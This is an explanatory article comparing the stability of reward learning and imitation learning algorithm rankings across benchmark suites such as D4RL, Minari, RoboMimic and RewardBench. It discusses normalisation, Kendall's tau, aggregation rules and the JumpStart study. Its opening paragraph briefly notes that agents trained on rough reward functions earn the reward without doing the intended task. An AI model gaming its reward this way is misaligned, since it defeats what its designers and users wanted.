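# Do rankings of reward learning and imitation learning algorithms hold across benchmark suites?

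## What the algorithms learn and how they are compared

Reward learning and imitation learning are branches of machine learning in which a program learns a goal or a behaviour from people or other demonstrators, rather than from a formula its designer wrote. Both are closely related to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Reinforcement learning works well in games, which come with a score, but less well for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) points out that it is unclear what reward function would capture such a task, and that a rough one often leads to behaviour that earns the reward without doing what anyone wanted. An imitation learning algorithm avoids the need for a reward function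 by copying recorded behaviour. A reward learning algorithm estimates the reward from demonstrations or people's judgements, and an agent then trains on the estimate.

Researchers compare these algorithms mostly by experiment. They run them on a benchmark suite, a fixed collection of test tasks with rules for running and scoring, and rank the algorithms by a score aggregated over the whole suite.

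### A task in miniature

A test task usually requires a series of decisions, each of which affects what the agent faces next. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) uses one with only four situations, or states. The agent starts in state 0. One action takes it to state 1 and from there to the goal, state 2, where it gets a reward of 1. The other action is a shortcut that leads straight to the goal half the time and to state 3, where the reward is −100, the other half. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The return is the total reward over one run, or episode, though many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ a little below 1. If we count each reward once and ignore the discount, the policy that takes the long route has a return of 1, and the policy that takes the shortcut has an average return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5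 × (−100) = −49.5.

Robot tasks have the same parts on a larger scale. The state may be a list of joint angles and velocities, the agent may see only an observation of it, such as a camera image, and a neural network represents the policy. Simulated test tasks also have a known reward function, which most real applications lack. Experimenters hide it from the learner and use it to score the learner's performance. Often they also use it to train the expert that provides the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained expert agents on the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning and recorded their behavior as the demonstrations, so none came from a person.

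### Learning from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning is the simplest method. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and actions, and the algorithm uses supervised learning to predict the action at each step from the observation. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, define the objective as minimising the total error between the teacher's and learner's actions over all recorded states. Cloning needs no reward and no further access to the environment. Its known weakness is compounding error. A slightly wrong action puts the learner in a state slightly unlike the recorded ones, which makes its next prediction worse and takes it further from those states. Ho and Ermon say this is why cloning tends to succeed only with a lot of data.

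Inverse reinforcement learning goes from behaviour back to purpose: it looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's conduct would be optimal, and an agent then trains on that function. The trouble is that many reward functions fit the same conduct. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on an older result about one large class of them. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ by

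r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms largely cancel along a path, so the best policy stays the same and no one can distinguish the two rewards from optimal demonstrations alone. But the two rewards can favor different policies if the environment changes. An agent may behave badly if its learned reward depends on where each action used to lead and the action now leads elsewhere. Many of the older algorithms also needed a lot of computation because they solved a full reinforcement learning problem each time they updated their estimate of the reward.

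Adversarial imitation avoids that inner loop. In Ho and Ermon's algorithm, GAIL, a second network, the discriminator, learns to separate the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes three repeated steps: run the current policy and store what happens, update the discriminator, then update the policy by reinforcement learning with a reward computed from the discriminator's output. If D is the probability the discriminator gives to "expert", a common reward is −ln(1 − D), which is 2.3 when D is 0.9 and 0.1 when D is 0.1. (According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the original paper labels the learner 1 and the expert 0, and most modern implementations do the reverse.) This reward is always positive, and a reward of constant sign can push an agent toward longer or shorter episodes,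 which is called termination bias.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. It nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on a simulated humanoid it matched the expert, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60%. On Reacher, a simple arm task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also used about as much interaction with the environment as it took to train the expert, whereas cloning used none.

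GAIL yields a policy and no reusable reward: once the learner matches the expert, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine designed AIRL to get the reward out. They fix the form of the discriminator as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy gives to action a in state s. The function g is the reward estimate, and h is there to soak up the ambiguity that Φ stood for above. On ordinary imitation tasks AIRL performed about as well as GAIL. When the environment changed between learning and testing, AIRL did far better. A suite without such changes would have shown no difference worth reporting.

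### Learning from comparisons

People can often tell good behaviour from bad even in tasks they cannot demonstrate. Few, for example, could steer a many-jointed robot with a body unlike their own. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people to compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behaviour. Three processes run at the same time: the agent acts and learns using the current reward estimate, the program sends pairs of clips to a person, and supervised learning refits the reward estimate to all the judgements so far.

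The link between judgements and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of estimated reward over the two clips. Then

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If two clips have equal summed rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first clip's sum is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with players in place of clips. Training searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Christiano and colleagues taught agents most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games they tried, using half an hour to five hours of human time per task and without showing the agents the true reward.

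The formula uses only the difference between the sums, so adding the same constant to both leaves every predicted choice unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from this that the raw score of a learned reward is not an absolute measure of value, and that one has to test the reward on comparisons held back from training and on the behaviour it leads to. The model is still the usual choice, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) applies it to agents that learn only from stored recordings.

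Developers of language models use the same formula with a prompt and two answers instead of two clips. To make a reward model, they typically copy an existing language model, alter its last layers so that it outputs a single number, and train it on triples of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *RewardBench*). Reinforcement learning can then adjust the original language model so that its answers score higher. Alternatively, in best-of-N sampling, developers leave the language model unchanged, generate N answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) study both uses in *RewardBench 2*. Here researchers rank the reward model itself, by how often it gives the better of two answers the higher score.

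### What goes into a score

Much of the testing happens offline, where the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and cannot interact with the environment before it is tested. Behavioural cloning suits this setting, but GAIL and AIRL do not because they need to interact with the environment as they learn. Offline reinforcement learning uses datasets that also record the reward at each step, so it can try to improve on the recorded behaviour. Strictly, it is neither imitation nor reward learning, but it is relevant to both. Researchers compare it with cloning on the same datasets, and it can supply the last stage of learning from comparisons, in which a learned reward labels the stored data and an offline algorithm trains a policy on them.

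Returns on different tasks come in different units. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, a widely used offline suite, rescale them:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

Other authors leave out the factor of 100, so a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists D4RL's reference returns as −280.18 for random actions and 12,135 for the expert. An agent with a return of 6,000 therefore scores about 51, or 0.51 without the factor of 100.

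D4RL defines "expert" differently for different tasks. For the running tasks, it is an agent trained by reinforcement learning; for a simulated hand, a policy trained to imitate people and then improved by reinforcement learning; for one set of mazes, a hand-written controller; and for a kitchen task, an estimate of the highest possible score. Expert performance also differs between suites. For *Minari*, a newer library of datasets, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) trained experts whose returns are 1.34 times those of D4RL's experts on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d, both running tasks. A return that scores 100 on D4RL's HalfCheetah scale would score about 75 on Minari's.

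This rescaling cannot change which algorithm comes first on a single task, but it can change which has the higher average across tasks, because it sets how much each task counts toward that average. If algorithm A leads B by 10 points on one task and trails by 8 on another, A has the higher average. Stretching the first task's scale by a factor of 1.49 shrinks A's lead there to 6.7 points, which gives B the higher average.

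Results vary by chance with the seed, the number that starts the random number generator and so determines the network's initial weights, among other things. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran each algorithm with three seeds. The offline method CQL, trained to lift a cube using demonstrations from six people, succeeded 56.7% of the time, give or take 40.3 points. Three runs that vary this much give little evidence of how well an algorithm typically performs. Freire and colleagues were able to use 15 seeds because their tasks are tiny.

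Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the size of the network. Trying many settings in the test simulator and keeping the best overstates an algorithm's performance, so D4RL's designers set aside some tasks for tuning and others for the final measurement. Researchers also choose which saved version of the policy to score. Mandlekar and colleagues report the score of the best version seen during training. Younis and colleagues do the same, and call it optimistic.

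### The main suites

The Gym-MuJoCo tasks, named after a programming interface and a physics simulator, are the oldest still in common use. The DeepMind Control Suite, from 2018, is another collection of control tasks and, according to Younis and colleagues, one source of environments for RL Unplugged, an offline collection. Mandlekar and colleagues' tasks and data are known as RoboMimic. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a suite for robots that follow written instructions.

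| Suite | What it contains | Expert source | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-MuJoCo | Simulated bodies that run, hop, reach or balance | Usually agents the experimenter trains | Return, often normalised |
| DeepMind Control Suite | Further simulated control tasks | None built in; RL Unplugged adds recorded data | Return |
| D4RL | Mazes, running, a dexterous hand, a kitchen arm, traffic, driving | Trained agents, planners, controllers, people | Normalised score |
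| Minari | 338 datasets, including a regenerated D4RL, Atari games, grid worlds and web navigation | Trained agents, planners, scripts, people | Normalised score in its published baselines |
| RoboMimic | Five simulated and three real manipulation tasks | Trained agents, one skilled person, six people of mixed skill | Success rate |
| LIBERO | 130 simulated manipulation tasks with written instructions | People, 50 demonstrations per task | Success rate |
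| RewardBench | 2,985 prompts with a better and a worse answer, on chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning | No demonstrations; verified answer pairs | Accuracy; chance is 50% |

Some of these names cover more than one test. Liu and colleagues built LIBERO for lifelong learning, in which a robot meets tasks one after another and loses access to the earlier data. *Libra-VLA* (2026), which presents a robot policy that maps camera images and an instruction to actions, instead uses LIBERO as four groups of ten tasks that vary the layout, the objects, the goal or the task length. RewardBench has a successor with 1,865 prompts, in which the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so chance is 25%. Malik and colleagues found that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Minari's version of D4RL follows the original procedures on newer software, but the data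 are not identical. Gavenski and colleagues argue that imitation learning lacks a standard evaluation method because its environments and metrics vary so widely.

One algorithm can beat another on some tasks and lose to it on others, as Younis and colleagues' baselines show. They compared behavioural cloning with TD3+BC, an offline reinforcement learning method with a cloning term added, on the regenerated D4RL data. TD3+BC won in the mazes, by 85.9 to 58.3 with a rolling ball and by 55.5 to 47.0 with a four-legged robot. It lost on all four tasks for the simulated hand, including opening a door, where it scored 1.3 and behavioural cloning scored 36.9. The team ran both methods from the same code library, with three seeds each and with settings that had not been retuned for the new data. If they had published only the maze results, TD3+BC would have looked like the better algorithm. A reader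 who sees a ranking from one suite therefore wants to know whether it would hold on another and, if it changes, whether the tasks, the demonstrations, the tuning or chance caused the change.

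## What it means for a ranking to be stable

A ranking from one suite holds on another if the same algorithms finish in the same order on both. Rankings rarely match completely, so rank stability is the degree to which the order is similar across two suites, or across two versions of one suite. The comparison only makes sense if both suites test the same algorithms and use the same rule for turning task scores into a ranking.

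Kendall's tau, the usual measure, takes the algorithms two at a time. Among m algorithms there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (m(m − 1)/2).

Suppose one suite ranks four algorithms A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Of the six pairs, four are in the same order in both rankings (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D) and two are reversed, so Kendall's τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Identical rankings give a τ of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. A pair that is tied in either ranking adds nothing to the numerator. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.33 means that two thirds of the pairs are in the same order, and a τ of 0 means that half are.

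### Scores, winners and significance

A ranking can stay the same even when every score changes. If every reward model scored exactly 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, τ between the two rankings would be 1. But a tiny change in scores can swap two algorithms that are half a point apart.

A stable score can also mean either a precisely estimated average or consistent results from run to run. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed. Running PPO more times would not lower that percentage, but it would give a more precise estimate of PPO's average score, because the standard error of an average over n runs is proportional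 to 1/√n. An experimenter with 100 runs can therefore get a stable ranking of averages even though someone who trains PPO once on this task still has about a 30% risk of failure.

A stable winner and a stable order are separate properties. Suppose two suites each rank the same ten algorithms, which form 45 pairs. If the suites differ only in swapping first and second place, they disagree on one pair and τ is 0.96, yet they have different winners. If they share a winner but reverse the other nine algorithms, they agree on only 9 pairs and τ is −0.6. A reader who only wants the best algorithm needs to know whether the winner is stable, while a reader choosing among the three that fit on a particular robot also needs to know whether the rest of the order is.

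A significance test checks whether chance variation between runs could explain algorithm A's lead over algorithm B on the tasks tested. A could beat B significantly on one suite and lose to it significantly on another, and both results could be correct. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, advise researchers to report confidence intervals instead of significance tests, partly because any trivial difference becomes significant with enough data. Chance still matters a good deal in their results. They trained five Atari-playing algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games. Published median scores had put one algorithm, OTR, above another, DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better.

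### How the aggregation rule can decide the winner

Suppose algorithm A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three tasks, and algorithm B scores 0.8 on all three. A comes first on two tasks and second on one, so its mean rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. But B has the higher mean score, 0.8 against 0.63. Two papers could therefore report identical scores on these tasks and publish opposite rankings, if one ranks the algorithms by mean rank and the other by mean score.

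A wins the first two tasks by 0.1 each and loses the third by 0.7. Mean rank ignores these margins, but under mean score A's one loss outweighs its two wins. Which rule is better depends on what the ranking is for. B is the safer choice for someone who does not know which of the three tasks will come up, and A is better for someone whose work resembles the first two.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend two further measures for reinforcement learning. The interquartile mean pools the normalised scores from all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target γ, which is usually 1, the score of the expert or human reference:

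optimality gap = average of max(γ − x, 0) over all scores x.

A lower optimality gap is better, and scores above the target don't reduce it further. Suppose one algorithm scores 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 3.0 on four tasks and another scores 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The first has the higher mean, 1.08 against 0.68, because of its 3.0 on a single task. The second has the higher interquartile mean, 0.7 against 0.6, and the smaller optimality gap, 0.33 against 0.43.

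Real results can be just as lopsided. Agarwal and colleagues compared eight algorithms on 55 Atari games, with scores scaled so that an average human gets 1. Two of the algorithms, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored above 50 on James Bond, which alone added more than 0.9 to each one's mean over the 55 games. The order of the algorithms changed with the choice of measure. The interquartile mean ignores how badly an algorithm does in its worst quarter of runs, but the optimality gap counts those failures. Some of the newer algorithms looked less impressive by the optimality gap, because they seemed to do worse on the games where they were below human level.

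### How a third algorithm can reverse two others

Another problem with rules based on ranks is that removing one algorithm can reverse the order of two others, even though their scores stay the same. If the order is A, B, C on three tasks and B, C, A on two more, B's mean rank is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/5 = 1.6 and A's is (3 × 1 + 2 × 3)/5 = 1.8, so B leads. Without C, A still beats B on three tasks and loses on two, but each loss puts A in second place instead of third. A's mean rank falls to 1.4 and B's stays at 1.6, so A leads.

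Opara and Arabas, in *Benchmarking Procedures for Continuous Optimization Algorithms*, show how a competitor could exploit mean ranks. In their example, algorithms A and B each win two of four test problems, so both have a mean rank of 1.5. Then a third algorithm enters that is slightly worse than A on every problem. It comes second on the two problems A wins, pushing B to third, and last on the two B wins. A's mean rank stays at 1.5 while B's worsens to 2.0. A team could therefore improve its standing by entering a slightly weaker copy of its own algorithm, and several optimization competitions have used ranks in some form. Opara and Arabas note that the problem disappears if an algorithm's score does not depend on its competitors. A mean of normalised scores meets this condition as long as the random and expert returns used for normalisation come from outside the comparison.

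Significance tests can also have the defect that the result for two algorithms depends on which others are in the experiment. In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) examined a common test that compares algorithms by their mean ranks over many datasets. Under this test, the difference between A and B can be significant when the other algorithms are C, D and E, but not when they are a different group. They recommend tests that use only the results of the two algorithms being compared, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

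Such reversals are common in practice. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models on each of the 57 school and professional subjects in the MMLU test by their average rank for accuracy, speed and output length. In 44 subjects, adding one model to the 15 most accurate could swap the order of two of the original 15. In world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

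### Performance profiles

In *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, Dolan and Moré (2001) argue that a few hard problems can dominate an average and that ranks don't show the size of an improvement. They propose dividing each solver's time on a problem by the fastest solver's time on that problem. A solver's performance profile is a curve that shows, for each factor f, the share of problems it solved within f times the fastest time. At f = 1, this is the share of problems on which it was fastest. With n problems, a change in one result moves a solver's curve by at most 1/n at any point.

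Because the best time depends on who took part, removing a solver can change the other curves. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, give an artificial example with three solvers and five problems. The table divides the results of solvers B and C by the best result on each problem, first with solver A in the comparison and then without it. Lower is better, and 1 is a win:

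| Problem | B, with A present | C, with A present | B, without A | C, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

When all three solvers are compared, C is within a factor of 2 of the best result on three problems and B on two, so C seems better than B. Without A, B has the best result on problems 2, 4 and 5. B is then within a factor of 2 of the best result on all five problems, while C is still within that factor on three.

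Gould and Scott saw the same thing with 207 real least-squares problems. The solver ma97 was fastest on 59% of them and diag on 34%. The curve for the third solver, mi35, lay below the other two up to a factor of 5, so mi35 looked worst. When Gould and Scott removed ma97, mi35 came out ahead of diag. They conclude that a profile reliably shows which solver is best but not how the others compare, and that anyone who wants a full ranking should remove the leader, redraw the curves and repeat.

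The profiles that Agarwal and colleagues recommend for reinforcement learning are curves showing the share of runs that score above each threshold. Scores are not divided by the best competitor's score, so removing one algorithm does not change the other algorithms' curves.

### Diversity against stability

Another way to keep C from affecting how A and B rank is to compare algorithms only in pairs and count which one wins on more tasks. In the five-task example above, A beats B on three tasks whether or not C is included. But the pairwise results can form a cycle. On the formal logic part of MMLU, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each time on two of three metrics, so no ranking agrees with all three results.

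The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that voting systems cannot avoid every difficulty of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, carry the proof over to benchmark suites by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. It covers suites that use only the order of the models on each task. With at least three tasks and three models, no aggregation rule can meet all of these conditions:

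- no single task dictates the overall order;
- if every task puts A above B, so does the overall ranking;
- the overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two;
- the rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of task orders.

The theorem does not cover suites that average scores, and it does not show how often a ranking will change or by how much. It guarantees only that some combination of per-task rankings causes a problem, and a real suite may never produce that combination. Gordienko and colleagues support this last point with tests of many small sets of models and metrics on MMLU. Majority voting among the metrics gave a consistent order in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random orders. Results were worse on OpenML, a public collection of machine learning datasets, where only 40 of 80 datasets gave a consistent ranking.

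Zhang and Hardt's trade-off between diversity and stability is a separate, empirical finding. They define diversity as how much the order of the models differs between the tasks in a suite, from 0 when every task gives the same order to about 1 when the orders are random. They define sensitivity as the largest change they can cause in the overall ranking without changing the order on any task. For suites that average scores, they do this by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between all models on that task in the same proportion, so the task counts for less in the average. (Changing the expert return used for normalisation has a similar effect.) For suites based on ranks, they keep the top 20% of models and search for the set of weaker models that most changes the order at the top.

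Zhang and Hardt measured the sensitivity of seven averaging suites and eleven ranking suites, on language, code and images. They express sensitivity as the share d of pairs that swap, which they also call τ; the usual Kendall's tau is 1 − 2d. More diverse suites were more sensitive, with a correlation between diversity and the share of swapped pairs of 0.96 for averaging suites and 0.61 for ranking suites. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has a diversity of 0.82, they could swap 54% of pairs, giving a Kendall's tau of −0.08. On GLUE, a set of language tasks with a diversity of 0.16, they could swap only 11%, giving a tau of 0.78, but one of its 87 models still moved by about 62 places.

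If A beats B on every task, no reweighting can put B first. Disagreement among tasks does not always make a ranking fragile, because the margins also matter. If A wins six tasks by 0.5 each and loses four by 0.01, the tasks disagree a lot, but cutting the weight of those six tasks by nine tenths still leaves A ahead. The sensitivity figures are also worst cases. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging change and allowed noise that left 1% or less of a task's answers intact, which almost removes the task. When they kept at least half of the answers, they could still swap 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a tau of 0.74. The 13% figure is a fairer guide to what a moderate change of weights could do.

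Even on a benchmark with low diversity, the winner can depend on which tasks are included. SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, has eight tasks and a diversity of only 0.13 in Zhang and Hardt's data. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked a different set of about 55 models on every possible selection of four of these tasks. The 70 selections produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders of the top three.

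### Subsets, separate suites and real use

Dehghani and colleagues compared rankings on different selections of tasks from a single pool. Researchers can also compare rankings across suites that different teams built separately, or compare a suite's ranking with how the algorithms perform in real use. People call a ranking stable in all these cases, but good agreement between random subsets of one pool is weak evidence that the ranking will hold across separate suites or in real use.

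Comparing rankings across random subsets of tasks tests whether a suite has enough tasks. Suppose algorithm A's lead over algorithm B has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across a large pool of tasks. The average lead over n randomly chosen tasks then has a standard error of 0.2/√n, which is 0.045 for 20 tasks and 0.022 for 80. If these averages follow a normal distribution, A leads in about 87% of samples of 20 tasks and 99% of samples of 80, so the ranking looks more stable as the suite grows.

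Now suppose another team draws tasks from a different pool, where the demonstrations come from people instead of trained agents and B leads by 0.03 on average, with the same spread. With 20 tasks in each suite, the chance that the two suites have different leaders is about 68%. With 80 tasks in each, it is about 90%. Adding tasks makes disagreement more likely because it reduces sampling error but leaves the difference between the pools unchanged. Random subsets of one suite cannot reveal that difference because they all share the same simulator, expert sources and scoring rules. A subset also shares tasks with the full suite, so τ between their rankings must reach 1 when the subset includes every task.

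*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work which found that suites that seem to measure the same capability can rank models differently.

Agreement between separate suites is better evidence, but it does not settle how the algorithms will rank in real use. Both suites may leave out the same conditions, such as the changes of environment that separated AIRL from GAIL. Any number of suites could rank the two methods as equal if none included such changes, and this would mislead someone whose robot has to work in a new building. Real use also has no fixed list of tasks with agreed weights. Checking a ranking against real use requires deciding which situations count and how serious a failure is in each, and those decisions can determine the order just as the aggregation rule does.

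### Why near-ties lower tau

τ can be low even when two suites measure the same thing. Suppose algorithm A is slightly better than B and ranks higher with probability p each time someone runs a suite with new seeds. Two independent runs put A and B in the same order with probability p² + (1 − p)² and in opposite orders with probability 2p(1 − p). On average, the pair adds the difference between these probabilities, (2p − 1)², to the numerator of τ. This is 0.64 when p is 0.9 but only 0.04 when p is 0.6. If many algorithms perform similarly, τ can therefore be low even between two runs of the same suite.

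Suppose a suite compares ten algorithms, five equally good and five equally poor. Every run separates the good from the poor, so the most useful finding, which five are worth using, is perfectly stable. But the order within each group is random. The separation fixes the order of 25 of the 45 pairs, and the other 20 cancel out on average, so the expected τ between two runs is 25/45, or 0.56. The two runs have the same winner only one time in five.

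Near-ties seem to be common in reinforcement learning. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined published results on Procgen, a suite of 16 games, and found that several methods presented as improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game. One had a 40–50% chance. On the DeepMind Control Suite, most of the algorithms they examined did not consistently rank above those they were claimed to improve on.

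A τ between two suites therefore needs a baseline. Repeating one suite with new seeds shows how much disagreement comes from the runs alone, and comparing random groups of tasks shows how much comes from the choice of tasks. The second baseline can be very low. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 160,000 trained policies, found an average τ of only about 0.26 between random groups, most of which had fewer than ten datasets. A τ of 0.45 between two suites is strong evidence that they differ in kind if random groups of the same size from a single pool agree at 0.95, but weak evidence if those groups agree at 0.5.

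## How the choice of tasks and demonstrations changes the ranking

The average τ of 0.26 between random groups of datasets comes from the most direct test so far of how much these rankings depend on the choice of tasks. Omi and colleagues used nearly a million GPU-hours to train 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. They tuned each algorithm separately on each dataset, so when the top algorithm changes, poor tuning is less likely to be the only reason.

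### How the JumpStart comparison works

The project, JumpStart, uses datasets in Minari's format. Half have continuous actions, such as motor torques. These consist of 28 datasets for MuJoCo, 12 for a simulated hand (Adroit), 8 for a ball rolling through a maze (PointMaze), 6 for a four-legged robot walking through a maze (AntMaze) and 3 for a kitchen arm. The other half come from Atari games, where the agent picks from a short list of joystick moves. Omi and colleagues recorded the Atari data themselves, about 100,000 steps per game, because Minari's own recordings were too small for the comparison. They left out tasks that every method solved easily and dropped datasets with almost no reward from the analysis, which left 52 games.

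Five of the algorithms run on both halves. BC is plain behavioural cloning, and BCP discards the recordings with the lowest returns before cloning the rest. BCQ and CQL are offline reinforcement learning methods that estimate future reward. BCQ chooses only among actions close to those in the data, and CQL keeps its estimates deliberately low. DT, the Decision Transformer, is a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent history and the return the user asks for. The other five run only on the continuous tasks. IQL and ReBRAC are offline reinforcement learning methods, and ReBRAC builds on TD3+BC. ACT, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy are imitation methods that predict short sequences of actions instead of one at a time.

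For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, Omi and colleagues tried about 200 hyperparameter settings and ran each final policy for 100 episodes. An algorithm's score on a dataset is the average over its best 25% of settings. To check this scoring method, they retrained one strong setting per pair with five new seeds. The new ranking agreed closely with the original, with a τ of 0.94 for the interquartile mean and 0.83 for the optimality gap.

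In JumpStart, a score of 1 means the average return in the dataset, so algorithms can easily score above 1 when the demonstrations are weak. On medium-quality pole-balancing data, BCQ, IQL and ReBRAC all score 11.13, an outlier that would dominate a plain average.

### Who leads on which tasks

ACT comes first on the 57 continuous datasets taken together, by both measures. On the separate collections the leader changes:

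| Collection | Datasets | Expert source | First by interquartile mean | First by optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 6 | A planner combined with a trained agent | ACT | ACT |
| PointMaze | 8 | A scripted controller | BCQ | BCQ |
| Adroit hand | 12 | People, trained agents and cloned policies | DT | DT |
| Kitchen | 3 | People | ACT | DT |
| MuJoCo | 28 | Trained agents | IQL | ACT |
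| Atari | 52 | Trained agents | BCP | BCP |

Some of these leads are tiny. On MuJoCo, the seven methods just behind IQL have interquartile means between 1.017 and 1.035, with confidence intervals of roughly ±0.03 to ±0.05. The MuJoCo datasets, which make up nearly half of the continuous ones, therefore barely distinguish these eight methods, and a change of winner on them is almost no evidence that one method is better.

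The contrast is clearer in the mazes. ACT beats BCQ on all six AntMaze datasets, which use a walking robot, and does so by 0.80 to 0.29 on one of the largest mazes. BCQ beats ACT on six of the eight PointMaze datasets, which use a rolling ball. ACT's lead is solid, but BCQ's might be luck. If the two algorithms were equally good and each dataset were a coin toss, one of them would win at least six of the eight about 29% of the time.

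The most convincing reversal is between BCQ and CQL. CQL comes last of the ten algorithms on the continuous datasets. On expert data for the simulated ant, it scores 0.32 and BCQ scores 1.00. On Atari, CQL has an interquartile mean of 0.91 and BCQ only 0.05, and the gap is several times wider than either confidence interval. Trained agents produced the demonstrations in both cases, so the kind of demonstrator does not explain the reversal. A simple coding error does not seem to be the cause either, since the original CQL code performed about as well as the tuned version on the continuous tasks. However, the Atari experiments use versions of both algorithms built for discrete actions, so the algorithms changed somewhat along with the tasks.

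*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) tested CQL, DT and BC on D4RL's running tasks and on two RoboMimic tasks, using recordings from trained agents in both. On D4RL, CQL scored 83.6, DT 77.5 and BC 38.7. On RoboMimic, DT succeeded 89.6% of the time, BC 57.2% and CQL 35.2%. CQL fell from first to last, and τ between the two orders is −0.33. With three algorithms, τ can take only four values, so the size of CQL's fall is better evidence than the coefficient.

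Bhargava and colleagues also changed which algorithm came first by changing only the timing of rewards, moving all the reward in each D4RL recording to its last step. CQL's score fell to 40.8, while DT's barely changed, at 76.6, which put DT first. They attribute this to CQL having to pass information about the reward back through many steps, whereas DT receives the desired return as an input at every step. Two suites with the same robots and demonstrations can therefore rank algorithms differently if they label rewards differently.

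DT's win also depended on which algorithms it was compared with. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) repeated the experiments with delayed rewards and added filtered cloning, which, like BCP in JumpStart, copies only the successful or highest-scoring recordings. Filtered cloning beat DT on seven of nine D4RL datasets and averaged 78.2 against DT's 75.4. On the two RoboMimic tasks, it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 86% for DT. These margins are small next to the variation between seeds, so the results do not establish that filtered cloning performs better. But it is simpler and trains about three times as fast, which leaves little reason to prefer DT on these tasks.

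Methods originally tested on a narrow set of tasks can do especially badly on others. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) compared ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets. Three of the algorithms were model-based, meaning they learn to simulate the environment and train partly on simulated experience. Their designers had originally tested them only on MuJoCo tasks. On every dataset that did not involve running or hopping, all three placed sixth or lower, and none beat behavioural cloning.

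### How often a smaller suite would pick a different winner

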